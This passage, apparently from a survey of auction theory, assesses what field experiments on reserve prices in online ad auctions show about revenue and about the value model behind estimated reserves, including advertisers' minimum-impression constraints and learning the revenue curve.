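This is good evidence that reserves raise revenue in real markets and that estimates from bid data are accurate enough to set them, but much weaker evidence for the model behind the estimates. Comparing old and new reserves measures the difference in height between two points on each market's revenue curve. If the old reserves were far too low, almost any sensible increase would have helped, whether or not values were lognormal or independent. The gain also does not show that the calculated reserves were the best ones, particularly since the reserves used were lower than those calculated. Testing that would require trying several reserve levels in the same market.

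Advertisers in the display-advertising experiment behaved in a way that the model leaves out. They seem to need a minimum number of impressions for a campaign to reach enough people. What an advertiser will pay for one impression then depends on how many others it has won, and a reserve in one auction can change its bids in the next. The researchers had to add this constraint to their model of bidding. Reserves still raised revenue in the experiment.

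Chawla and colleagues point out that setting reserves below the calculated optimum also helps a seller learn the revenue curve, because the seller keeps seeing bids on both sides of the estimated peak. A reserve at the peak would hide all bids below it.
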